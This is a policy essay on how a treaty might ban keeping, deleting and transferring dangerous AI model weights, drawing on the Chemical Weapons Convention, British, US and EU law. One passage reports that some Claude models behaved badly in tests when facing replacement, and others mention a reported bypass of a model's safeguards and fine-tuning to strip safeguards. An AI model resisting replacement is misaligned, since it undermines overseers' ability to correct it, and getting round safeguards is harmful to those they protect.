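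Criminal law works the same way. Downloading a file is not an offence if Parliament only later makes it a crime to possess it. But anyone who still has the file when the law takes effect starts committing an offence then, and this does not make the law retrospective.

A ban on retaining chemical weapons would, by itself, have put every state that had them in breach on the day it joined, because no state can destroy thousands of tonnes of nerve agent immediately. Article I therefore also requires each state to destroy the weapons it owns or possesses, weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and weapons it abandoned in another country, such as the shells that Japan's army left in China. Article IV sets the timetable, and a state that keeps to it may lawfully hold the remaining weapons until they are due for destruction.

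The Convention does not require a state to declare or destroy chemical weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977, as long as they stay buried, or that it dumped at sea before 1985. Corroded shells are dangerous to dig up, and hardly anyone could still use them. A forgotten backup of Model M would not deserve the same exception, because anyone who found a readable copy would have the complete, working model.

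### Destruction by percentages

The CWC's timetable for the most dangerous weapons, those based on Schedule 1 chemicals, ran for ten years from the Convention's entry into force. This table applies its percentages to 40,000 tonnes of agent, about what Russia declared, and to a hundred copies of Model M:

| Deadline | Minimum share destroyed | Agent left | Copies of Model M left |
|---|---|---|---|
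| April 2000 | 1% | 39,600 tonnes | 99 |
| April 2002 | 20% | 32,000 tonnes | 80 |
| April 2004 | 45% | 22,000 tonnes | 55 |
| April 2007 | 100% | none | none |

Each stage of destroying its chemical weapons left an army able to mount fewer attacks. But a holder of Model M that deleted 99 of its hundred copies would still have all of the model's capabilities, so it cannot partly comply by deleting some of them.

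Partial compliance mattered a great deal for chemical weapons because the largest holders missed their deadlines. Russia did not finish destroying the first 1 per cent of its stockpile until 2003, three years late. The treaty's members could postpone the final deadline by at most five years, to April 2012. By then the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile and Russia a little over 60. The other members let both continue under closer reporting. They could be patient because inspectors had seen tens of thousands of tonnes destroyed. A state that had deleted 90 of its hundred copies of Model M could not show comparable progress.

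The stages also protected rivals from each other. Two hostile states could each burn a fifth of their weapons, check each other's progress and go on to the next stage, without either becoming much weaker than the other. If the same two states both hold Model M, each keeps the full capability until it deletes its last copy. Nobody can reliably prove that a last copy is gone, so the first state to delete would have to trust the other's word that it had done the same.

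Deletion is quick. Overwriting a terabyte at one gigabyte a second takes under 17 minutes, whereas the United States spent more than thirty years and around $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons. An AI treaty could therefore set a deadline of days. If negotiators wanted intermediate stages, they would have to base them on something other than the number of copies. The parties might first move every copy to declared sites, then encrypt the copies and divide the key among several governments so that none could decrypt them alone, and finally delete them. Each step would reduce what a holder could do at short notice, but only with the copies it had declared.

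### Britain's two offences

The closest existing law to a ban on retaining a model is section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The section makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI generator of child sexual abuse images. Section 99 prohibits the same acts, except possession, for tools that create fake intimate images of adults.

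Both sections apply to a "thing", which includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. That covers a file of weights as well as a website. They differ in most other respects:

| | Section 72 (child abuse images) | Section 99 (intimate images of adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the tool | Somebody made or adapted it for use in creating such images | A reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for that use |
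| Ignorance | A defence to possession and supply, if the person had no cause to suspect | No separate defence |
| Unrequested receipt | A defence to possession, if the person did not keep it for an unreasonable time | Not needed, since possession is lawful |
| Precautions | No defence | A defence, if the person took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |

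Neither offence requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant wanted to create an image. Under section 72, they need only prove that the thing was made for that purpose and that the defendant has it. A defendant who didn't know what it was has to prove their ignorance. Section 99 depends on how the conduct would look to a reasonable outsider who knew all the circumstances.

People investigating or preventing crime have the same defence under both, as do the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a separate testing defence lets a minister permit organisations to possess child abuse image generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do. Licensed evaluators under an AI treaty would need the same permission to keep a model that had failed their tests.

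Internet companies are exempt from both offences when they merely carry a user's data or store it temporarily to pass it on. A company that hosts a user's file is also exempt if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Under a rule like this, a cloud company would not be retaining Model M just because a customer had put an encrypted copy in rented storage.

### Why Parliament banned possession of only one

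According to the factsheet, offenders train ordinary image models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. The law already banned the images but not the fine-tuned models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, came across a web page linking to models of 128 named victims. A ban on possession is easy to defend here, because hardly anyone outside law enforcement and testing has an innocent reason to keep such a model.

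The offence is easy to defend partly because it covers such a narrow object. According to the factsheet, it "will not criminalise AI developers". Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the Lords debate in March, in which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that the bill did not address general-purpose models that users can easily manipulate into producing the same images. Parallel Parliament also records the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron saying that ministers had narrowed her original proposal until it covered only files that somebody had "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse, though the word "exclusively" isn't in the Act. She wanted online services to assess the risk that people would use them to make such material, but the Lords rejected this by 145 votes to 121.

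Parliament came close to banning possession of the other kind of tool as well. Baroness Bertin, who had led an independent review of pornography, moved an amendment, recorded by Parallel Parliament, that would have created two possession offences. One covered software whose primary purpose was to create intimate images of another person. The other covered any software held with the intention of creating them, including a general-purpose model. Both allowed a defence of reasonable excuse, and a court could have ordered the offender to delete the software. The Lords voted for the amendment, according to Solicitor News.

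*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) had already explained that the government's ban would target the people and companies that design, supply and profit from the tools, not the individuals who use them. In the Commons on 14 April, policing minister Sarah Jones asked MPs to reject Bertin's amendment. According to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), she said a possession offence would not make "a meaningful difference", not least because people access many of these tools online without possessing them. The Act does not include the offence.

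Jones was right about websites, because their users never hold the weights and lose access when the site closes. The argument is weaker for tools that people download. Someone who downloaded an image model in May 2026 could keep it after the ban on supply took effect in June, whatever happened to the supplier, though creating a fake intimate image of somebody without consent was already a separate crime. Child abuse image generators are often downloadable models that offenders fine-tune and sell to one another, so a ban on supply would have left offenders with the copies they already had.

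An AI treaty would face the same division. If Model M is closed, governments can deal with its developer. If the developer published the weights, thousands of people already have the file, and only a ban on retaining it applies to them.

Section 99, the narrower of the two offences, came into force first, on 29 June 2026, and the Home Office gave police guidance in October in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves most starting dates to regulations made by ministers. In late August, its official text still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning the ban on possession had not begun. Anyone who deletes such a file before the ban begins will not have committed the possession offence.

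### Holders who do not know what they have

A person can keep something prohibited without knowing it. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Officially, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, still had any. This happens routinely with computer files, because backup systems copy whatever is on a disk without anyone deciding to keep it.

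Under the CWC, a state that finds old chemical weapons after making its first declaration has 180 days from the discovery to report them. That is reasonable for old shells, which somebody has to identify and make safe, but a few days would be more suitable for a file that its finder could copy in minutes. The defence for unrequested receipt in section 72 sets no fixed period and requires only that the person did not keep the file for an unreasonable time.

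Even deletion can leave it unclear whether someone still has a file. When a user deletes a file, the computer often only marks the space as free, and special software can recover the contents until something else overwrites them. In 2006 the Court of Appeal in London held that a man who had deleted indecent images of children from his computers no longer possessed the images he could not retrieve. By that test, possession depends on the holder's skill, so an intelligence agency that deleted Model M in the ordinary way would still possess it, while a hospital that did the same might not.

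The harder case is a holder who knows they have the file but not what it can do. People can discover a model's abilities years after training. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an OpenAI model a set of arithmetic word problems, and it got about 18 per cent right. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step", it got about 79 per cent right. The weights were the same both times. If a treaty had listed an ability like that, somebody else's experiment would have turned every holder's permitted model into a prohibited one.

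The ignorance defence in section 72 would work fairly well here. The hospital that uses Model M to summarise letters did not know about the prohibited capability and had no reason to suspect it. It could no longer claim ignorance once it heard the news. An international agency could remove uncertainty about when holders lose the defence by publishing a notice that named Model M and gave every holder, say, thirty days to delete it.

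Such a notice would miss some people, including those who hold a fine-tuned version under another name and do not know where it came from. It would also advertise the model. If 10,000 people had downloaded Model M and 99 per cent of them obeyed, 100 copies would remain, and their holders would now know what the model could do. The agency might do better to warn the developer and the large hosting companies privately first, so that the file would be harder to find by the time the public heard about it.

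### Existing models in the draft superintelligence treaty

Unlike section 72 and the CWC, the draft superintelligence treaty would leave existing models in use, even those trained with more compute than it would allow for a new model. *If Anyone Builds It* counts between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, each trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. According to the commentary, nobody could feasibly stop people from using them, because developers have published the weights of many of them, but preventing large modifications is feasible. The draft therefore limits only their further training.

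The draft is much stricter about hardware. Within 120 days, each party would have to locate its large chip clusters, list them and move them to declared facilities. It would then have to update the list at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction. The corresponding articles put no such duties on the holders of weights. Article IV requires a government that discovers an illegal training run to report and halt it, but does not require it to delete the unfinished model. A run that stopped at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would leave a checkpoint trained with five times the permitted compute.

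Some of the precedents in the commentary went further. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that each navy had to scrap, and the START treaty required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The governments knew where all those ships and warheads were, but nobody knows where every copy of a published model is.

That reason doesn't apply to closed models, though. A company that keeps its weights in a few data centres could delete them, and closed models have usually been more capable. But an order to delete only closed models would give developers who expected it a reason to publish their weights first, since open models would be exempt. It would also take useful tools away from customers. The order would achieve little if the best open models were nearly as good, but a lot if the closed models had an ability that no open model had.

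Because the draft exempts any AI created before the treaty enters into force, every developer that saw the treaty coming would also have a reason to finish its largest training run first. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, but it set that cut-off after the fact, so nobody could rush to meet it. The CWC created no such incentive because states had to destroy all their chemical weapons, including any made just before the deadline.

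The draft was written with the models of August 2025 in mind, and it treats models below the ban's threshold as safe only with the algorithms of that time. The exemption expands with each stronger model that appears before governments sign an agreement. A fixed cutoff date in the past would limit it. Models from before that date could stay in use, while holders of later models above the compute limit would have to delete them or ask the agency for permission to keep them.

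### Promises to preserve old weights

Some developers have promised to keep certain models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it deploys for significant internal use after that date. Earlier that year, when OpenAI was retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive for future historians.

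Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping a copy. In tests with invented scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement, and the company thought a less final retirement might make this less likely. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also thinks models might have interests that matter morally. If they do, deleting the last copy could be a serious matter for the model's own sake, a concern that doesn't arise when destroying sarin.

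A national law implementing a treaty would override a company's promise to keep a model's weights, but the reasons for the promise would remain. The weights may also be evidence. Investigators who want to know in 2030 why a model misbehaved in 2026 will need that model, much as police need to keep a weapon until the trial. Some governments were glad to get rid of chemical weapons because they leak and need guards, but a developer would save almost nothing by deleting a terabyte of weights.

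One possible compromise follows the precedent of smallpox. After eradicating the disease, governments agreed to confine the virus to laboratories in Atlanta and Siberia, which the World Health Organization inspects. They have argued since the 1980s about whether to destroy these stocks. Supporters of keeping them want to use the virus in research on vaccines and drugs, while opponents worry that it could escape. An AI treaty could allow one sealed archive of prohibited models, with the key divided as described above, and let researchers apply to run the models under supervision.

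The dispute over smallpox also matters less than it did, because destroying the last vials would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good. Scientists have published its genome, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built a close relative, horsepox, from DNA ordered by mail. Similarly, deleting every copy of Model M would not stop its developer from training it again if the developer kept the data and the training code. Unless a ban on retaining covered those too, deletion would only cause a delay.

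### Leaving the treaty with a copy

The length of that delay matters most if a state withdraws. Article XVI of the CWC allows a state to leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. No state has done so. A state that left after destroying its weapons and production plants would have to build new plants, buy precursors and fill munitions. This would take much longer than 90 days and give its neighbours time to react.

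Leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much more useful to North Korea because it had been allowed to keep its spent nuclear fuel. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, in storage at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the following month and extracted the plutonium. It conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

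A state that has kept a copy of Model M has nothing to extract or build, and can load the file onto its chips within minutes of leaving the treaty. If it has deleted every copy but kept the training data and code, the delay depends on how many chips it has. With the 8-bit arithmetic used earlier, 100,000 H100s could repeat the training run in 12 days, well within the notice period, while 16 would need 200 years. Deleting the weights therefore achieves little unless the treaty also limits chips.

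The commentary on the draft superintelligence treaty openly states that the treaty's hardware rules would also make chips easier to strike in a crisis, by concentrating them in a few known places. It cites the bombing of Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. Bombing data centres could stop a departing state from training new models or running existing ones on a large scale. But it would not destroy a copy of Model M on a portable drive, which the state could run on sixteen chips in any building with enough power.

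A divided key would be a better safeguard. The departing state would leave with an encrypted file and one share of the key, and the other governments could refuse to supply the rest. This would work only if the state had handed over every copy while it was still a member, and a government already thinking of leaving would have good reason to hold one back.

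## Transferring weights and giving access

A government that hands its copy of Model M to an international archive has transferred it, and Article I of the CWC makes no exception for transfers made for a good purpose. In 2013, when governments wanted to ship Syria's chemical weapons abroad for destruction, the UN Security Council authorised them to acquire and transfer the weapons. An AI treaty would need to include similar permissions for archives, and for evaluators who receive a prohibited model to test it.

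### What the CWC lets states send

Article I forbids states to transfer chemical weapons "directly or indirectly" to "anyone", which includes allies, companies, armed groups and private individuals, whether or not their country belongs to the treaty. "Indirectly" covers sales through middlemen. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a textile-dyeing chemical that Iraq turned into mustard gas. The shipments passed through other countries. A Dutch court convicted van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes.

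The Convention doesn't define "transfer", but the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines it as involving both the physical movement of mines across a border and the transfer of "title to and control over" them. An army that moves its own mines to a base abroad therefore hasn't transferred them. This definition would suit weights badly, because software companies usually license their products and keep the title. Drafters could instead leave out title and consider only who can read the file.

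For chemicals with permitted uses, the Convention has graded rules:

| Chemicals | Who may receive them | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (e.g. sarin) | Other member states, only for research, medicine or protection | Both governments notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state |
| Schedule 2 (e.g. thiodiglycol) | Other member states only, since April 2000 | Governments declare their yearly imports and exports |
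| Schedule 3 (e.g. phosgene) | Any country, for permitted purposes | If the buyer's country is not a member, its government must certify the use, the quantity and the end users, and promise no onward transfer |

Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Convention, so its restrictions on trade with non-members now affect few buyers. But the restrictions gave chemical importers a reason to want their governments to join. The draft superintelligence treaty in If Anyone Builds It would apply the same pressure by allowing only members to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

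The rules also make an exception for very small amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1. Laboratories use it in diagnostic tests, and thirty days' notice was too slow for them. States may therefore send up to five milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes if they notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer. An AI treaty could not copy this exception, because Model M is useful only if all of it is transferred.

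### What changes when the object is a file

A state that sends an ally five of its ten tonnes of nerve agent has only five left, which discourages such transfers even without a treaty. If it divided all ten tonnes among a thousand recipients, each would get ten kilograms. A state that sends an ally a copy of Model M keeps its own, as does everyone who later passes the model on. If each holder sent the file to one new person a day, a single copy would become more than a thousand in ten days and more than a million in twenty.

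The thirty days' notice would work well for weights because a developer knows in advance when it plans to give a partner a copy. The notices from both governments would also give inspectors a list of authorised holders.

The promise not to transfer the model onward would be much harder to check. A bank that secretly passes on Model M keeps its own copy, so an inspector would find nothing missing, just as after a theft of the weights.

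The developer could make leaks easier to trace by altering a few weights differently in each recipient's copy, by amounts too small to affect the model's behaviour. It could then use these marks to identify who leaked a copy. However, two recipients could find the marks by comparing their files, and heavy fine-tuning might obscure them. Even when the marks work, the developer can use them only after a leak.

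### Publication

A developer that publishes Model M puts the file on a server and lets other people copy it. Whether it has transferred anything before the first download is a legal question that courts have also struggled with in copyright cases. In 2008 a US judge ordered a new trial for Jammie Thomas, who had shared songs online, after deciding that he had wrongly told the jury that making the files available counted as distributing them. A 1996 copyright treaty avoids this problem by giving authors a separate right to control whether their works are made available to the public. An AI treaty should likewise use the wording "transfer or make available", so that a prosecutor doesn't need to find someone who downloaded the file.

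Governments can sometimes stop a physical transfer after it has begun. In October 2003, authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme to an Italian port, and Libya abandoned the programme that December. Model M can reach a recipient in a little over two hours. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, points out that developers who publish weights cannot withdraw access to them. A company can take down its own download page, but this only stops further downloads from there.

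Nobody can recall a published model, so testing has to come before publication. If testers discover Model M's prohibited capability a month after release, it would be unfair to punish a developer that had tested the model properly for the earlier downloads. A developer that skipped the tests has a much weaker excuse. Each further download would be a new transfer, so the developer should have to take the file down as soon as it learns what the model can do.

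In the United States, a ban on publication might also be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Even if the opinion had stood, it would not have settled the matter for weights, because people cannot read a trillion weights to exchange ideas as programmers do with source code.

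### Five acts and how well the verb fits

"Transfer" fits some ways of sharing Model M much better than others:

| Act | Who gains the weights | How well "transfer" fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the file to someone | The recipient | Fully |
| Publishing it | Everyone who downloads it | Well, if the text covers making it available |
| Hosting somebody else's file for download | The host and everyone who downloads it | Well, but the host may not know what it is supplying |
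| Storing one's own copy on a foreign server | The server's owner, if it can read the file | Poorly, if only the sender has the key |
| Answering users' queries | Nobody | Not at all |

Platforms that host other people's files are a useful place to stop transfers, because one platform may supply thousands of recipients. But a platform may also hold too many files to test, so a treaty could follow Britain in exempting hosts that don't know what they are hosting and act promptly when they find out.

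Storing a backup on a foreign server moves the weights across a border without necessarily giving them to anyone. Since 2016, American export rules have allowed a company to store controlled but unclassified software abroad without this counting as an export if, among other conditions, it encrypts the file from end to end and doesn't store it in certain countries, such as China or Russia. Giving someone the key, knowing that this will release the software to them, requires the same permission as giving them the software. This is a sensible rule for weights, since a person with an encrypted copy and no key can't use them.

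The rule protects an encrypted backup better than a working copy, because chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model. A company operating the foreign server may then be able to read them. The government there can also seize the machines. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* required any member with another state's chemical weapons on its territory to make "the fullest efforts" to have them removed within a year. An AI treaty could give the server's country the same duty, but its government would first have to know the encrypted file was there.

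### Queries and the ban on assistance

A customer who sends Model M a question receives text. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, as leading companies usually do, and can refuse the next question. Tech Policy Press describes such cross-border use as access to a capability without possession of the technology. But if the text contains a working exploit, the customer may have everything needed for an attack.

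The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closer to this situation. Its first article, quoted in If Anyone Builds It, bars nuclear-armed members from transferring nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons". The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe that allied aircraft would drop in a war. It has argued since the 1960s that this is lawful because American forces keep control of the bombs unless a war begins, at which point the treaty would no longer apply.

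A developer that filters every request to Model M also keeps control in this sense. It gives up much of that control if it lets a foreign ministry run a private version with no filters or logs. Letting the ministry fine-tune the model through the developer's website has a similar effect, because customers can use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. A ban on transferring control could cover both arrangements even though the ministry never receives the weights.

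The CWC doesn't mention control, but subparagraph (d) of Article I forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. A state can breach this clause without ever handling a weapon. A government assists if it lends a weapons programme its chemists, encourages if it promises diplomatic support, and induces if it offers money. The person helped doesn't have to be bound by the treaty, because the clause refers to activities "prohibited to a State Party". A government that helped a private chemist make sarin would be in breach even if the chemist's country had never joined.

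For AI, the clause would cover many acts that don't transfer weights, such as a government supplying chips for a prohibited training run, paying a foreign company to attempt one, or sending engineers to remove a model's refusals. It would also cover a government that let an allied army use its hosted copy of Model M to attack a power grid. On a strict reading, the host government might also be guilty of use, because the model would be running on its chips. Assistance would be easier to prove, because it wouldn't require deciding whether the army or the host was the user.

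Whether the assistance clause applies depends on what the user does. Answering the bank's questions about its own software doesn't assist a prohibited act, so a host could keep serving the bank and cut off the attackers. This is a big advantage over a ban on transferring the weights, which has to cover the whole model regardless of how the recipient would use it.

The clause is also weak against attackers who hide their purpose. Article I does not mention knowledge, but under the general law of state responsibility, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. A host that serves sixty customers from one cluster may not know that one of them is probing a power station. A treaty would need to add duties to check who customers are, keep logs and act on warnings, because otherwise a host could strengthen its defence by monitoring its customers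 less.

The draft superintelligence treaty turns "assist" from a prohibited act into a duty. Each member must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence, on the view that refraining from helping others build it would not be enough. The draft quotes transfer bans from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the protocol on blinding lasers, but its own central promise has no such ban. That omission fits a treaty on something that doesn't exist yet, but Model M already exists and could be transferred.

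### American controls on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department made weights a controlled export for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send closed weights anywhere if the developer had trained the model with 10^26 or more operations, according to JD Supra. The rule would have covered Model M, which was trained with exactly 10^26. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy, and added exceptions for destinations it considered safe. The aim was to spread AI among trusted users and keep it from strategic competitors, so applications to send weights to China would have faced a presumption of denial.

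The rule dealt with several of the acts in the table. It set security conditions for storing advanced weights in countries where they might be diverted (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rule text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also includes a warning to companies that rent out computing to look carefully at certain foreign customers training models above the threshold. Such a customer could obtain controlled weights without anyone sending it a finished model.

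But the rule exempted published weights, however much computation was used to train them. Model M's developer would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to a company in Brazil, but could have posted them online without one, even though a Chinese weapons laboratory could then download them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. This makes sense for an export control, because withholding a model is pointless if a competitor can download a better one. But it also meant that a developer anywhere in the world could loosen the American rule by publishing a stronger open model, which would exempt more closed ones.

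The department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. A new rule removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The old rule "has never been enforced", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

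The November rule instead requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. That many chips would need around four years to repeat Model M's training run, even with fast 8-bit arithmetic, but they could run between 1,300 and 3,000 instances of the finished model today. The rule is therefore much better at slowing training than at stopping people from using a stolen or published model.

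### The order of June 2026

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government treated giving foreigners access to two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as an export. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that a particular export needs a licence. The letter applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that it arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

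The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method was essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Digital Policy Alert records that the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the order on 30 June. The department reserved the right to act again, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

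Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is released. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The government might answer that a user can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to recovering source code from an ordinary program, which engineers can do with a lot of work. American rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as releasing its source code.

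Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds.

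The critics' reading of "export" is better. The government's worry still made some sense, because a foreign attacker with unrestricted access to a strong hacking model may not need its weights. One legal theory discussed in the Harvard essay addresses that danger more directly. It would treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. Sending somebody a working exploit could then be a transfer, while the model that wrote it stayed lawful. The June letter controlled the whole model, so even people who wanted help with accounting lost access.

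The order took effect the day it arrived, whether or not it was legal. No government could have done that to a published model. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The US government has so far put few limits on publication. The voluntary system for reviewing new models that the White House completed in August reportedly leaves out open-weight models (Tech Brew, *The White House sets open weights free*).

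### The verbs of the EU AI Act

European law covers hosted models without having to treat access as an export. For most banned practices, such as social scoring, Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids companies and others to place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Placing on the market means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's preamble lists online interfaces, along with downloads and physical copies, as ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market, so a company that only answers queries is also a supplier.

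Putting a system into service includes supplying it to its first user and starting to use it oneself. A company that built a banned system and used it only in its own offices would be in breach, even though it had transferred nothing.

Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't list possession among its prohibited acts, and the 2026 amendments on sexual image generators didn't add it. Someone in Lyon who keeps a banned generator on a drive therefore doesn't breach the Act by having it, though French criminal law may apply. Britain's ban on child abuse image generators, by contrast, will cover possession once it is in force.

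These verbs come from product safety law, and they suit a regulator that deals with businesses. A treaty would need wider ones, because a gift of weights between two friends or two armies is not commercial activity. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but a disarmament treaty has to bind the users of those systems. The phrase "for the first time" is also hard to apply to files. EU guidance applies it to each individual product, which is clear enough for physical goods but leaves open whether every download of a model is a new product.

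### Whether a ban on transfer can be enforced

A transfer leaves more evidence than development or retention does, and investigators can find it without access to a secret laboratory. It has two parties, either of whom may keep records, boast or inform on the other. A commercial supplier also has contracts, invoices and customers. Publication is even easier to detect, because a publisher who wants people to use the model must say where to find it, and an inspector can then download it.

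The advantage is smaller when both parties want secrecy. Two allied governments can exchange Model M on a drive in a diplomatic bag, and neither has any reason to complain. The drive leaves very little evidence, unlike shipments of thiodiglycol, which involved ships, customs forms and storage tanks. The ban would therefore be easiest to enforce against companies and open publishers, and hardest against the intelligence services that could do the most with the model.

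The more serious objection is that one successful transfer can defeat the ban. If inspectors stop 99 of a hundred equal shipments of nerve agent, the buyer gets 1 per cent of what it ordered and has to run the same risks again to get more. But a single successful transfer of Model M gives the buyer the whole model, even if inspectors stop the other 99 attempts.

Extra holders, like extra copies, also add to the risk of a leak. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in any year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is about 10 per cent with one holder and 87 per cent with twenty. A transfer ban is therefore much more useful while few people have the weights, which is also when a developer can most easily offer hosted access instead.

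A ban can be worth having even if it eventually fails. If Model M stays closed for a year, the bank and thousands of other organisations can use the hosted version to repair their software before attackers get the weights. A leaked copy that the large platforms refuse to carry will also reach fewer people than an official release. Having fewer users reduces the danger from a capability such as fraud, where the danger grows with the number of users, but it helps very little if a single user could do catastrophic harm.

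Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens after a leak. The American rule of 2025 would have lifted its controls on a closed model once a stronger model was public. If a disarmament treaty did the same, a government that disliked the ban could end it by arranging a leak. If the ban stayed in full, criminals would have the model while law-abiding defenders were forbidden to get it. The better course is to keep the ban on further transfers but license defenders to receive copies, as the CWC lets states exchange small amounts of nerve agent for protective work.
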